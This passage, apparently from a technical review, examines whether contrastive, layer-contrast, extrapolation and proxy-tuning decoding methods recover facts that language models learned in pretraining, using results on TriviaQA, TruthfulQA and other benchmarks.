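A separate model can be too strong to provide a useful contrast, just as an early layer can be too weak. O'Brien and Lewis used LLaMA-65B as the stronger model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Contrasting it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the score from 51.0% to 56.8%, while contrasting it with a fully trained 7B model lowered the score to 49.9%. With a version of the same 7B model taken a tenth of the way through training, the score was 57.0%. This affects the *DoLa* paper's comparison with two-model contrast, because its main experiments used LLaMA-7B as the weaker model. Chuang and colleagues also tried smaller models on GSM8K and still found DoLa better.

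PruneCD creates its weaker model by skipping a few layers of the full model and running the rest, including the last ones. In the TriviaQA test, the pruned model's predictions had an average entropy of 2.27, and on average 15.5 of its top 25 tokens matched the full model's. To choose which layers to skip, Yu and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much each removal lowered the model's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA, looking for the largest drops. This selection also provides too little information to add many facts, but it does fit the method to TruthfulQA.

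In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead damage the model's attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on earlier tokens. They block attention to punctuation in the lowest layers and to content words in the layers above, then contrast the damaged predictions with the normal ones. In their example, Llama 2 7B correctly names baseball as the most popular sport in Japan, but switches to sumo when attention to these tokens is blocked. Sumo is a plausible stereotype, the kind of answer that the contrast should make less likely.

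A single early layer may also not suit every token. END, the method in Wu, Shen and colleagues' *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025), therefore scores each candidate token by how its own probability changes across layers. It takes the token's probability at each of several upper layers, rescales these values to add up to one, and computes their entropy. Entropy is low if the probability rises late and high if it stays steady. END then multiplies the token's final probability by e^(−λ × entropy), where λ sets how strongly entropy is penalized.

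Suppose Seattle has a probability of .50 at each of four layers, while Olympia goes from .01 to .01, .02 and .35. With λ = 0.5, Seattle's score falls to .25 and Olympia's only to .28, so Olympia scores higher. But a late rise in probability indicates a token's type more than its truth. In an example about Sun Yat-sen, the probabilities of the surnames Li, Ma and Chen rose sharply in the upper layers, as did that of Sun. The change in a token's probability across layers may therefore help a model choose a name over a filler word without helping it choose the right name.

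### Results on plain recall

DoLa is known mainly for its results on TruthfulQA. Chuang and colleagues reported that it raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points across four sizes of LLaMA. LLaMA-33B gained the most, reaching 49.1%, because its refusal rate fell by 30 points to 8.2%. Its truthfulness alone fell by 6 points. Truthfulness improved at the other three sizes, and controlled retests help to show how much of such gains is recall. The paper did not test DoLa on TriviaQA or any similar benchmark.

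O'Brien and Lewis found that two-model contrast made recall worse. With LLaMA-65B as the stronger model, a 1.5B model as the weaker and β = 0.5, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. Because TriviaQA's answer lists were incomplete, they checked by hand 100 answers marked wrong from each method and found that about half were right. Their adjusted TriviaQA estimates are 85.8% without contrast and 83.7% with it. With samples of 100, the uncertainty in these estimates is roughly as large as the gap between them, so the original scores are better evidence of a loss.

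The experiment shows only that this contrast harmed recall. O'Brien and Lewis reused the settings from their reasoning experiments, and a smaller β might have done less damage. Case B suggests how the loss could arise. A 65B model answers most TriviaQA questions correctly, and the 1.5B model will also answer many of the easier ones correctly. On those questions, the contrast adds little to the correct answer's score, and a rare alternative can overtake it.

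Contrastive decoding seems to help reasoning because it subtracts the weaker model's error-prone tendencies. O'Brien and Lewis found that it made the model copy less from the question. In a hand-checked sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the model left out slightly fewer steps but made more arithmetic errors. When they removed the worked reasoning from the prompt, the consistent gain on GSM8K disappeared. A one-word answer to a trivia question has no chain of steps for the method to improve.

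Later studies did test layer contrast on recall, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Natural Questions is a set of real search-engine queries, which *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* describes as more varied in wording than trivia questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that each study counted as matching the reference. The first four models and Llama 2 7B Chat are tuned, and Llama 2 7B is a base model.

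| Model | Newer method | TriviaQA: greedy | DoLa | Newer method | Natural Questions: greedy | DoLa | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | PruneCD | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | PruneCD | 52.3 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | PruneCD | 33.4 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | PruneCD | 65.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
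| Llama 2 7B Chat | END | 44.4 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 21.8 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | LayerCake | 41.1 | 41.1 | 51.1 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |

DoLa changes every score by less than one point. This is expected because the early layers' distributions are nearly uniform, and contrasting with a nearly uniform distribution leaves the greedy answer in place. PruneCD and END gain more, but at most 2.5 points. On TriviaQA, the 8B model answers about 55 more of the 11,313 questions correctly with PruneCD than with greedy decoding. On TruthfulQA, however, PruneCD raised the same model's combined score from 37.3% to 79.0%. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to answers that open with "I have no comment" and then explain the uncertainty, which the automatic judges rate as both truthful and informative.

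LayerCake's gain of 10 points on TriviaQA is the exception. If it holds up, it would be good evidence of recovery, because the contrast uses only the model's own weights and a few settings. But the result comes from one model, and the scoring appears to be lenient. LayerCake also reports F1, which measures word overlap with the reference and penalises surplus words. F1 rose by only 5.4 points, to 45.5. An answer that matches the reference exactly has a perfect F1, so the share of exact matches cannot exceed the average F1. The 51.1% must therefore include answers that do not match exactly, perhaps long responses that contain the right name. If so, longer answers would have a better chance of counting as correct.

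Some apparent gains come from the mask, not the contrast. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying the mask alone to three base models, sampling at a temperature of 0.9. On TriviaQA, the mask scored 44.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, 54.5% with Mistral-7B and 53.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, above DoLa's best scores of 41.9%, 53.3% and 53.2%. Ordinary sampling scored 39.1%, 51.3% and 50.0%, but that comparison is less clean because every other method included a penalty for repeated words. The mask helps here by stopping the sampler from drawing unlikely tokens. It would not change greedy decoding, because it never removes the top token.

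DeLTa fits a straight line to each token's logits over the last few layers and reads off a value at or just beyond the final layer. Its recall scores do not support the claim by He and colleagues that it extracts factual knowledge beyond what the mask provides. For Qwen and Llama, they used validation runs to choose the settings, which were a line through the last two layers, read off at the last one. That line passes exactly through the final layer's logits and leaves them unchanged, so only the mask has an effect, and DeLTa's scores with these models are identical to the mask's on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. With Mistral, where the line did smooth the logits, DeLTa scored slightly below the mask on both.

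Researchers are still looking for better layers to contrast. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention patterns instead of next-token distributions to choose the early layer. The method matches or beats DoLa on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, a test in which the model picks the true continuation of a passage, but the paper leaves free-form answers to future work.

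### Recall in longer answers

In a biography, unlike a short answer, a method can raise accuracy by leaving out false claims, adding true ones, or both. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, counted both kinds of claim with an automatic check against Wikipedia. Applying DoLa to a tuned 7B LLaMA model reduced false claims per biography from 12.2 to 3.8, but it also reduced true ones from 13.8 to 11.8. The average share of true claims rose from 57% to 75%.

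Factuality tuning trains a model to prefer its own answers that have a higher share of supported claims. Adding DoLa to it raised this share further in three of four tests. For the first LLaMA model, the share rose from 81% to 86% on biographies and from 71% to 77% on medical questions. For Llama 2, it rose from 78% to 79% on medical questions but fell from 90% to 87% on biographies. The number of true claims rose in both medical tests and fell in both biography tests. The test sets covered only 59 people and 50 medical conditions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

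The best sign of recovered facts came from Llama-2-7B-Chat without factuality tuning. DoLa raised the number of true claims per biography from 19.0 to 21.0 and reduced the number of false ones from 6.4 to 5.2. On medical questions, DoLa raised the same model's true claims from 9.6 to 11.5, but it also raised false claims from 5.5 to 8.3.

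## Can comparing models of different sizes predict facts that neither has learned?

Contrastive decoding also works as a forecast of a larger model's output. If a token's logit rises from a small model to a large one, it may rise further in a still larger model, so continuing the trend might give that model's answers without training it. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that contrast does this under certain assumptions. Their theorem is the most direct challenge to the idea that decoding can't go beyond what pretraining stored, because a larger model would know facts that both smaller ones lack. The proof is sound, but its main assumption is least plausible for rare, arbitrary facts.

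### The extrapolation theorem

Chang and colleagues write the contrast with a temperature T on the weaker model:

z(v) = z_s(v) − z_w(v)/T

This is the earlier rule with strength β, apart from overall scale, where T = (1 + β)/β. For example, β = 0.5 gives T = 3.

The theorem assumes that T is greater than 1 and that every token's logit is linear in the logarithm of model size. If n is the number of parameters, the second assumption means that

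z(v) = a(v) + b(v) log n

Each token can have its own a and b, but these must stay the same across the whole family of models. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Substituting the two models' sizes, n_s and n_w, into the contrast gives (1 − 1/T) a(v) + b(v) (log n_s − (1/T) log n_w).
2. Taking out the factor (1 − 1/T) leaves (1 − 1/T) [a(v) + b(v) (T log n_s − log n_w)/(T − 1)].
3. The square bracket is the token's own line, read at a new size n_h with log n_h = (T log n_s − log n_w)/(T − 1).

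The new size doesn't depend on the token, so the contrast gives the logits of one hypothetical model with

n_h = (n_s^T / n_w)^(1/(T − 1))

parameters. The factor (1 − 1/T) acts as a temperature of T/(T − 1), so it leaves the greedy answer unchanged.

Chang and colleagues mainly used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. If the stronger model has 6.9 billion parameters and the weaker has 70 million, the hypothetical model has 6.9²/0.07, or about 680 billion, parameters at T = 2. At T = 4 it has the cube root of 6.9⁴/0.07, or about 32 billion. Its size is very sensitive to T. It has only 11.5 billion parameters at T = 10 and 6.6 quadrillion at T = 4/3, and it would be infinitely large at T = 1.

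The theorem helps explain why contrast works best between models from the same family. If the weaker model had been trained on different text and therefore mentioned Biden more often than Trump, the contrast would treat that difference as an effect of size and push the answer towards Trump.

### Why a nominal 680B model is not a real one

If logits followed straight lines as models grew, a token's loss, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, could fall and then level off, but it could not stay flat and then drop, because the softmax of straight lines always gives a loss curve that bends upwards. Yet in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe token losses that stay flat and then drop. They trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters and fitted each token's loss with a curve that has a plateau, a sharp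 drop and a second plateau. Together, the fitted curves closely reproduced how the average loss changed with size.

The fitted curve has built-in plateaus, so it may make learning look more abrupt than it is. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) reports that Pythia's predictions of some tokens improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved at several. The sudden cases could also be noise, since the study had no repeated training runs at each size. A straight line may therefore be a fair approximation for many tokens but a bad one for others.

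In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested open models on obscure facts that can't be worked out from other knowledge, such as the founding years of particular institutions. Across 93 models, overall accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Within each of seven tiers of obscurity, however, Li describes accuracy with an S-shaped curve that has its own midpoint. The overall trend predicts roughly how many such facts a larger model will know, but not their answers.

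Accuracy can follow an S-curve as models grow even if the logits change linearly, because the softmax turns a straight line into an S-curve. At the bottom of the curve, however, there may be no slope to measure. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters by asking them for scholarly references on 24 topics. Recall improved with model size and with the amount of published work on the topic. The smallest models produced fabrications from a template instead of partly remembered references, so extending a trend from them would extend the template.

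Capacity is a further problem because the hypothetical model's size is only a number assigned by a formula. Li cites an estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a real 680B model could hold about 1.4 trillion bits, while the two Pythia models together could hold about 14 billion.

### Obvious blindness

Linear extrapolation can also lose facts that both models have learned, which Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models give a high probability to "bees", but only the stronger one gives much probability to "invertebrates". The contrast therefore ranks "invertebrates" first, which is not fully correct because many invertebrates can't fly.

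The following invented probabilities show how this happens. The contrast row uses T = 2 and gives each token's score before rescaling, on the same scale as the stronger model's probabilities.

| Model or method | Bees | Invertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | .50 | .005 |
| 410M | .54 | .07 |
| 1.4B | .55 | .09 |
| 6.9B | .56 | .10 |
| Contrast of 6.9B and 70M | .63 | 2.00 |
| Limit of a curve that levels off | .56 | .11 |

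"Invertebrates" is 20 times as likely under the largest model as under the smallest, so the contrast multiplies its probability by 20 again. The middle sizes show that most of this growth is already over. This is the same problem as in the Paris and Lyon example, but here the extra models make it detectable.

Contrasting a large model with a small one can sharply lower the probability of correct words in very predictable text. When Chang and colleagues tested the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden", contrast at T = 1 gave the correct next word a probability near zero at every position, because the small model could predict it too.

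### Asymptotic probability decoding

Chang and colleagues' alternative, asymptotic probability decoding (APD), estimates the probability that each token would approach as model size grew without limit. Fitting a curve for every token while answering would require running the whole family of models, so APD trains the small model to supply the correction instead:

1. Seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, read a million lines of Wikipedia. For each context, the method records the probabilities of the 20 tokens that the largest model favours most and a sample of less likely ones.
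2. A copy of the 70M model, contrasted with the 6.9B model, proposes a limiting probability P for each token.
3. A small neural network tries to draw a curve through the recorded probabilities that ends at P. For a falling probability, the curve is P + a·e^(−max(0, b(s − d))), where s is the logarithm of model size and a, b and d are positive. For a rising one, the method first replaces each probability p with 1 − p.
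4. Training adjusts the small model and the curve network together to reduce the misfit. It also penalises curves that overshoot the 6.9B model's recorded value and large changes to the small model's logits.

Without the last penalty, the small model tended to learn logits of zero for every token, which leaves the 6.9B model's predictions unchanged. After training, APD discards the curve network and contrasts the 6.9B model with the adjusted small one, which takes the same compute as ordinary contrast. The training never compares predictions with the actual next word, so Wikipedia mainly provides contexts rather than correct answers.

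### Results of extrapolating across sizes

For long-form text, Chang and colleagues used FactualityPrompts, in which a model continues sentences from Wikipedia. At similar levels of variety, 42.2% of the names Pythia produced with ordinary contrast were missing from the relevant Wikipedia pages, compared with 41.1% with APD. For OPT, another open model family, APD lowered the share from 38.2% to 34.1%. Severe repetition was more common with APD in both families. Human raters scored APD slightly higher for factuality, at 2.07 out of 5 against 2.00, but they judged only 150 prompts and often disagreed.

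The main measure for question answering was perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model gives the correct answer an average probability of about one in eight, so lower is better. Only two tests in the table omit the helpful facts or passage that another version of the same test includes.

| Test | Pythia 6.9B | Contrast | APD | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
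| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.44 | 7.60 | 7.38 | 7.90 |
| ARC (school science) | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| QASC (science), with supporting facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia questions), without the passage | 5.43 | 5.03 | 5.02 | 4.98 |

APD beats the real 12B model on the first three tests, but this isn't good evidence that it reproduces a larger model's knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, its improvement over the 6.9B model is about ten times the 12B model's. APD also raises accuracy there from 65.8% to 68.5%, while the 12B model reaches 66.0%. The larger model gains so little on this test that extrapolating the effect of size is unlikely to explain APD's gain. The contrast between the models more likely corrects something else, such as a bias toward common words.

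On the tests closest to plain recall, QASC and SQuAD with the question alone, APD does not do meaningfully better than ordinary contrast. Both methods come close to the 12B model. But Chang and colleagues chose the best of 19 temperature settings for each method using the same questions on which they reported results, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

Results were less favourable for other model families. With OPT, ordinary contrast beat APD on CommonsenseQA, and both were slightly worse than the unmodified model on LAMBADA. The clearest failure was with Qwen1.5 on SQuAD without the passage, where the 4B model's perplexity rose from 5.04 to 5.15 with contrast and 5.10 with APD. The real 7B model scored 3.24, so it had evidently learned many answers that couldn't be predicted from the trend across the smaller models. Chang and colleagues suggest that the small range of sizes,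 from 0.5B to 4B, may explain the weak results for Qwen.

A more literal form of extrapolation also did poorly. It ran all seven Pythia models on each question and fitted the curves directly, but it lowered perplexity on CommonsenseQA only from 8.38 to 8.25 and did slightly worse than the unmodified model on LAMBADA. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the individual curves. If so, APD's advantage depends on learning a smoother correction across many contexts, which would help little with an isolated fact.

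Contrasting models of different sizes can fail much more badly on other tasks. *EpiCoDe* (2025) reports two runs in which contrasting a 7B model with a weaker 1.5B Qwen2 model reduced math accuracy from about 57% to 16%.

### What a trend across models can contain

A trend can still produce a correct answer that neither model ranks first on its own. In the earlier Washington State case, both models ranked Seattle first, but contrasting them put Olympia first. The information bound still applies to the two sets of weights together, so a fact recovered this way might go beyond what either model stored separately, but not beyond what pretraining stored in the pair.

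Suppose that neither model has learned anything about a little-known painter's birthday, and both give all 365 dates the same probability. Every date has the same trend, so the extrapolated model gives them equal probabilities too. In practice the probabilities would vary slightly for irrelevant reasons, and the contrast would amplify those differences, so the resulting date would be random. A real 680B model might give the right date because it had the capacity to store a sentence that the smaller models were trained on but failed to learn.

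Chang and colleagues' experiments can't settle whether any facts fall between these cases, because they excluded questions whose correct answers were outside the 6.9B model's top 20. This removed most of the questions on which the stronger model shows no sign of having learned the answer.

### Extrapolating across layers

Researchers can also extrapolate across the layers of a single model. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) do this in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* when the model's predictions change abruptly near the end of the network. They take the most likely tokens whose probabilities rise or fall steadily over roughly the last ten layers, fit a straight line to each token's probabilities, and extend it, usually to about five layers past the last real one. They then contrast the extrapolated probabilities with those from an earlier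 layer, chosen by the entropy of its predictions.

On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, extrapolation alone raised LLaMA-7B's score for choosing the best answer from 25.6% to 26.8%. Using the entropy-selected layer for contrast gave 32.7% without extrapolation and 36.1% with it, compared with 32.2% for DoLa. With LLaMA-33B, however, the full method scored 29.9%, below the unmodified model's 31.7%. Extrapolating every token's probability instead of only the steady ones lowered the 7B score to 30.5%, and extrapolating too far made performance fall rapidly as unwanted tokens rose to the top of the ranking.

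Das and colleagues inspected the model's predictions on 100 prompts sampled from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, but did not measure recall on the first two. The predictions settled earlier for those two sets than for TruthfulQA, which suggests that extrapolation has less to add there. DeLTa's results are consistent with this explanation, since its line through the layers did not improve recall beyond what the mask achieved. In tests by He and colleagues, straight lines fit the logits well only near the top of the network, where they explained about 90% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B.

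An extrapolated layer also has no weights of its own, so it can only recombine information from the layers below, whereas a real extra layer could add facts learned in training.

That evidence doesn't always move towards the truth, either. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) gives the example of a question about what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name. The correct answer, that cats can't ask, ranks highest at a middle layer, but the last layers shift towards "catnip", so continuing their trend would strengthen the wrong answer.

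Some answers can't rank first at any point on the line, however far it extends. In Ranade's proof, one set of scores for three answers is 3, 2 and 1, and another is 2, 3 and 1. Every point on the line through them has the form 3 − λ, 2 + λ and 1. The third answer could rank first only if λ were both above 2 and below −1, which is impossible. The same arithmetic applies to a contrast between two models.

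TRACE therefore chooses a different correction for each question, sometimes returning to an earlier layer instead of extending the trend. Across 15 models and three benchmarks, it raised the score for choosing the best answer by an average of 12.3 points, with no losses. It ranks a supplied list of answers, so these gains show better selection among those answers, not recall of a missing fact.

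## What does combining tuned and untuned models show about where facts come from?

Comparing a large base model with a small one shows what changes with size. Adding a tuned version of the small model lets researchers combine pretraining at one size with tuning at another and test which stage supplies the facts. Most of the evidence suggests that pretraining does, while tuning mainly changes the kind of answer a model gives. But tuning can also teach facts, and it can make stored facts harder to recall.

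### One formula, two groupings

Two groups arrived at the same formula. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call the method emulated fine-tuning, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call it proxy-tuning. It adds the effect of tuning a small model to the logits of a large base model:

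z(v) = z_large(v) + [z_tuned(v) − z_small(v)]

Here z_large and z_small are the logits of the two base models, and z_tuned are those of the small model after tuning. In terms of probabilities,

p(v) ∝ p_large(v) × p_tuned(v) / p_small(v)

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each answer as one token.

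| Model | 1955 | Paris (correct) | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base | .50 | .20 | .30 |
| Small tuned | .02 | .38 | .60 |
| Large base | .60 | .35 | .05 |
| Combined | .03 | .84 | .13 |

The small tuned model ranks a place first, as the question requires, but it is the wrong place. The large base model gives Paris seven times the probability of Beijing, but it ranks the year of birth, 1955, first. Tuning divided the small model's probability for 1955 by 25 and roughly doubled its probability for each city. Applying the same changes to the large model makes the year much less likely and leaves the ratio between Paris and Beijing almost unchanged. The combination ranks Paris first, although none of the three models does so alone.

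The same sum can also start from the small tuned model:

z(v) = z_tuned(v) + [z_large(v) − z_small(v)]

The bracketed term now contrasts two base models, using the pure ratio of the original contrastive rule. Paris is a recovered fact if the starting point is the large base model and an imported fact if it is the small one, though the output is the same either way.

Like ordinary contrast, the method can boost very unlikely tokens too much. Mitchell and colleagues tried switching off the base-model contrast for tokens outside the small tuned model's most likely 95%, 90% or 80%. This did not consistently reduce errors, which averaged 0.289, 0.352 and 0.348 per response, compared with 0.300 without the limit.

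### The tuning term as a reward

Mitchell and colleagues read the difference between the small tuned and base models as a reward, meaning a score for how good a response is. The derivation has three steps:

1. Suppose tuning maximises the average reward r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x, minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and its base. The KL divergence measures how far tuning has moved the probabilities.
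2. The best possible tuned model is then π_tuned(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.
3. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π_tuned(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response, so only the ratio affects how responses compare.

Giving the large base model the same reward and the same β multiplies its probabilities by the small models' ratio, which is the formula above. This holds exactly only for whole responses, so the method is an approximation because it rescales the probabilities after every token.

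The derivation works for any tuned model, whatever it learned in tuning. If tuning had taught the small model where Yo-Yo Ma was born, the reward would favour Paris. Calling the term a reward therefore doesn't show that it contains only preferences about style or behaviour.

### Which stage reduces factual errors?

Mitchell and colleagues compared four combinations of pretraining and tuning:

| | Small-scale tuning | Large-scale tuning |
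|---|---|---|
| Small base model | Small tuned model | Down-scaled combination |
| Large base model | Up-scaled combination | Large tuned model |

The experiments used three model families. For Llama 2, the small and large models had 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 256 everyday prompts from a set of chatbot conversations and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual inaccuracies in each response and measured helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

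The researchers then rescaled factuality and helpfulness so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1. Averaged across families and prompt sets, up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factuality and less of the gap in helpfulness. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness. This suggests that most of the factual advantage of a large tuned model comes from its pretraining.

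GPT-4 was a noisy judge, though probably a better one than the crowdworkers. On 100 responses, its labels matched theirs only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any error. Random labels would have matched GPT-4's about 50% of the time, because it found errors in about half the responses. Mitchell and colleagues carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

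The design can't separate the effect of stored facts from several other influences. A response can contain fewer errors because it makes fewer claims, and GPT-4 was not instructed to count true ones. A larger base model may also understand questions or reason better, which would reduce errors even if it stored no additional facts. The tuning term may also contain facts. The tuned Llama 1 models were versions of Vicuna, which was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT and could have picked up facts from ChatGPT's answers. The formula also subtracts the small base model, so part of the gain may come from amplifying the differences between the two sizes.

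The specific tokens where the large model changes the probabilities are more informative. The up-scaled probabilities stayed close to the small tuned model's for most tokens but differed greatly for a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the large differences was at the calorie count. We would expect this pattern if the small tuned model can handle most of the wording and the large one matters mainly for the facts.

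### Proxy-tuning: stance, format and recall

Liu and colleagues tested the same formula with a different small tuned model for each task. All the models in the table are Llama 2 models or derived from them. For TruthfulQA, the 7B model is a chat model. For TriviaQA, it is a model trained on 88,000 trivia questions, and for CodexEval, a programming test, it is a model trained further on code. Scores are percentages.

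| Test | 7B tuned | 13B base | 13B proxy-tuned | 13B directly tuned | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3 | 49.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 38.6 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 36.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| CodexEval | 68.9 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

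On open-ended TruthfulQA, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned 70B model's answers were truthful, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model and 60.0% for the base model. The proxy-tuned model gave slightly fewer informative answers than the directly tuned one (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that decoding-time methods may preserve knowledge better than changing the weights does.

Two other results make that explanation doubtful. The 7B chat model alone gave true and informative answers more often than the directly tuned 70B model, although it presumably stores far fewer facts. When the test supplied the possible answers, the directly tuned 70B model beat the proxy-tuned one by 9 points. The proxy-tuned model's advantage in open-ended answers therefore probably comes from how it handles misleading questions.

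The token analysis by Liu and colleagues supports this. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most when the 13B model was proxy-tuned included "There", as in "There is no scientific", "common", as in "is a common myth", and "provide", as in "I cannot provide". In maths answers, proxy-tuning raised the probability of its chosen tokens by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where it gives the result.

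This is good evidence that style and stance changed, but weaker evidence that facts didn't. The TruthfulQA analysis included only words that appeared at least 100 times, and a name that answers one question would rarely appear that often. Also, completing the right side of an equation requires arithmetic rather than recall of facts about the world.

Varying the strength of the tuning term makes the change in stance easier to see. When Liu and colleagues multiplied it by values from 0.2 to 2, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning made the model decline more questions. The ability to tell truth from falsehood may come from pretraining. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raised a tuned 7B model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 39% to 73% by adding a signal from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining.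 The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 37% to 34%.

TriviaQA is a better test of recall. Proxy-tuning raised the 13B model's score from 36.8% to 55.9%, but the tuned 7B model scored 55.8% by itself, so the larger base model added almost nothing. Much of the 19-point rise probably came from learning to give short answers in the expected form rather than from recovering facts, since the test required an exact match.

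With the 70B base model, proxy-tuning reached 62.7%, almost 7 points above the small tuned model and close to the 63.1% from direct tuning. The gain over the small model is the best evidence in these experiments that facts came from the larger model's pretraining. Proxy-tuning drew out facts the 70B model had already stored, without changing its weights.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* requires models that split text into the same tokens, but the later method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that requirement by having each model predict the next byte. Steering the base model Llama 3.1 8B this way, with tuned and base versions of the 1B OLMo 2 model, raised the 8B model's MMLU score from 27.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, to 59.5%. The tuned 1B model scored only 35.2% alone, so it could not have supplied most of the answers. The 8B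 model already had the knowledge and reasoning ability, and steering mainly helped it use them in this format. Since the models reasoned before answering, the gain can't all count as recall.

The coding results show that tuning can change a model's knowledge. The proxy-tuned 13B base model scored 65.7%, below the 68.9% that the small code model scored alone. The small model had trained on a large amount of extra code, and the larger model's general pretraining added little. How much the tuning term contributes depends on what the developers taught the small model.

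### Two gains that look like new knowledge

Liu and colleagues also used proxy-tuning to update GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly stopped in September 2021. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. They retrieved ten articles per question through Google and continued pretraining a 7B Llama 2 model on all of them. Contrasting this model with its earlier version raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers.

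Here the facts were imported from the 7B model, which belongs to θ in the earlier information bound and had been trained on news that GPT-3.5 had not seen. The 7B model scored only 37.2% alone, but subtracting its earlier version cancels errors that the two versions share and leaves mostly what the articles changed. The test favoured the method because Liu and colleagues had retrieved the articles specifically for the test questions. A system that can retrieve the right article could also show it to GPT-3.5 directly.

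By contrast, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models*, recover facts from the model's own pretraining. Their method switches between a tuned model and its base:

1. The tuned model proposes the next token.
2. A separate 13B classifier decides whether the token is critical, meaning that it belongs to something like a name, date or number that must be exact.
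3. If so, the base model replaces it with its own most probable token. Otherwise, the tuned model's token stays.
4. Both models continue from the text so far.

The classifier learned from answers in which the Llama 2 70B chat model had marked the critical parts, about 11% of the tokens, whether or not they were correct. It therefore learned where facts tend to appear in an answer, without guidance about which facts were true.

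The table shows the percentage of responses that contain a correct answer, for the combination and for greedy decoding from each model alone. The prompts for the base models began with five example questions and answers.

| Model | TriviaQA: tuned | Combined | Base | Natural Questions: tuned | Combined | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 52.7 |
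| Llama 2 13B | 75.9 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.7 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 80.1 | 76.6 | 43.1 | 47.3 | 35.3 |

Asked which artist married Jane Asher in 1981, the tuned 70B model answers Paul McCartney, while the combination correctly answers Gerald Scarfe. The combination uses only the original model and its tuned version, so the name was a stored fact that the tuned model failed to express. Jin and colleagues describe the base model's factuality as the ceiling for their method. The combination sometimes scores higher than the base model, but for Mistral they attribute this to example questions that suited the base model poorly and lowered its score.

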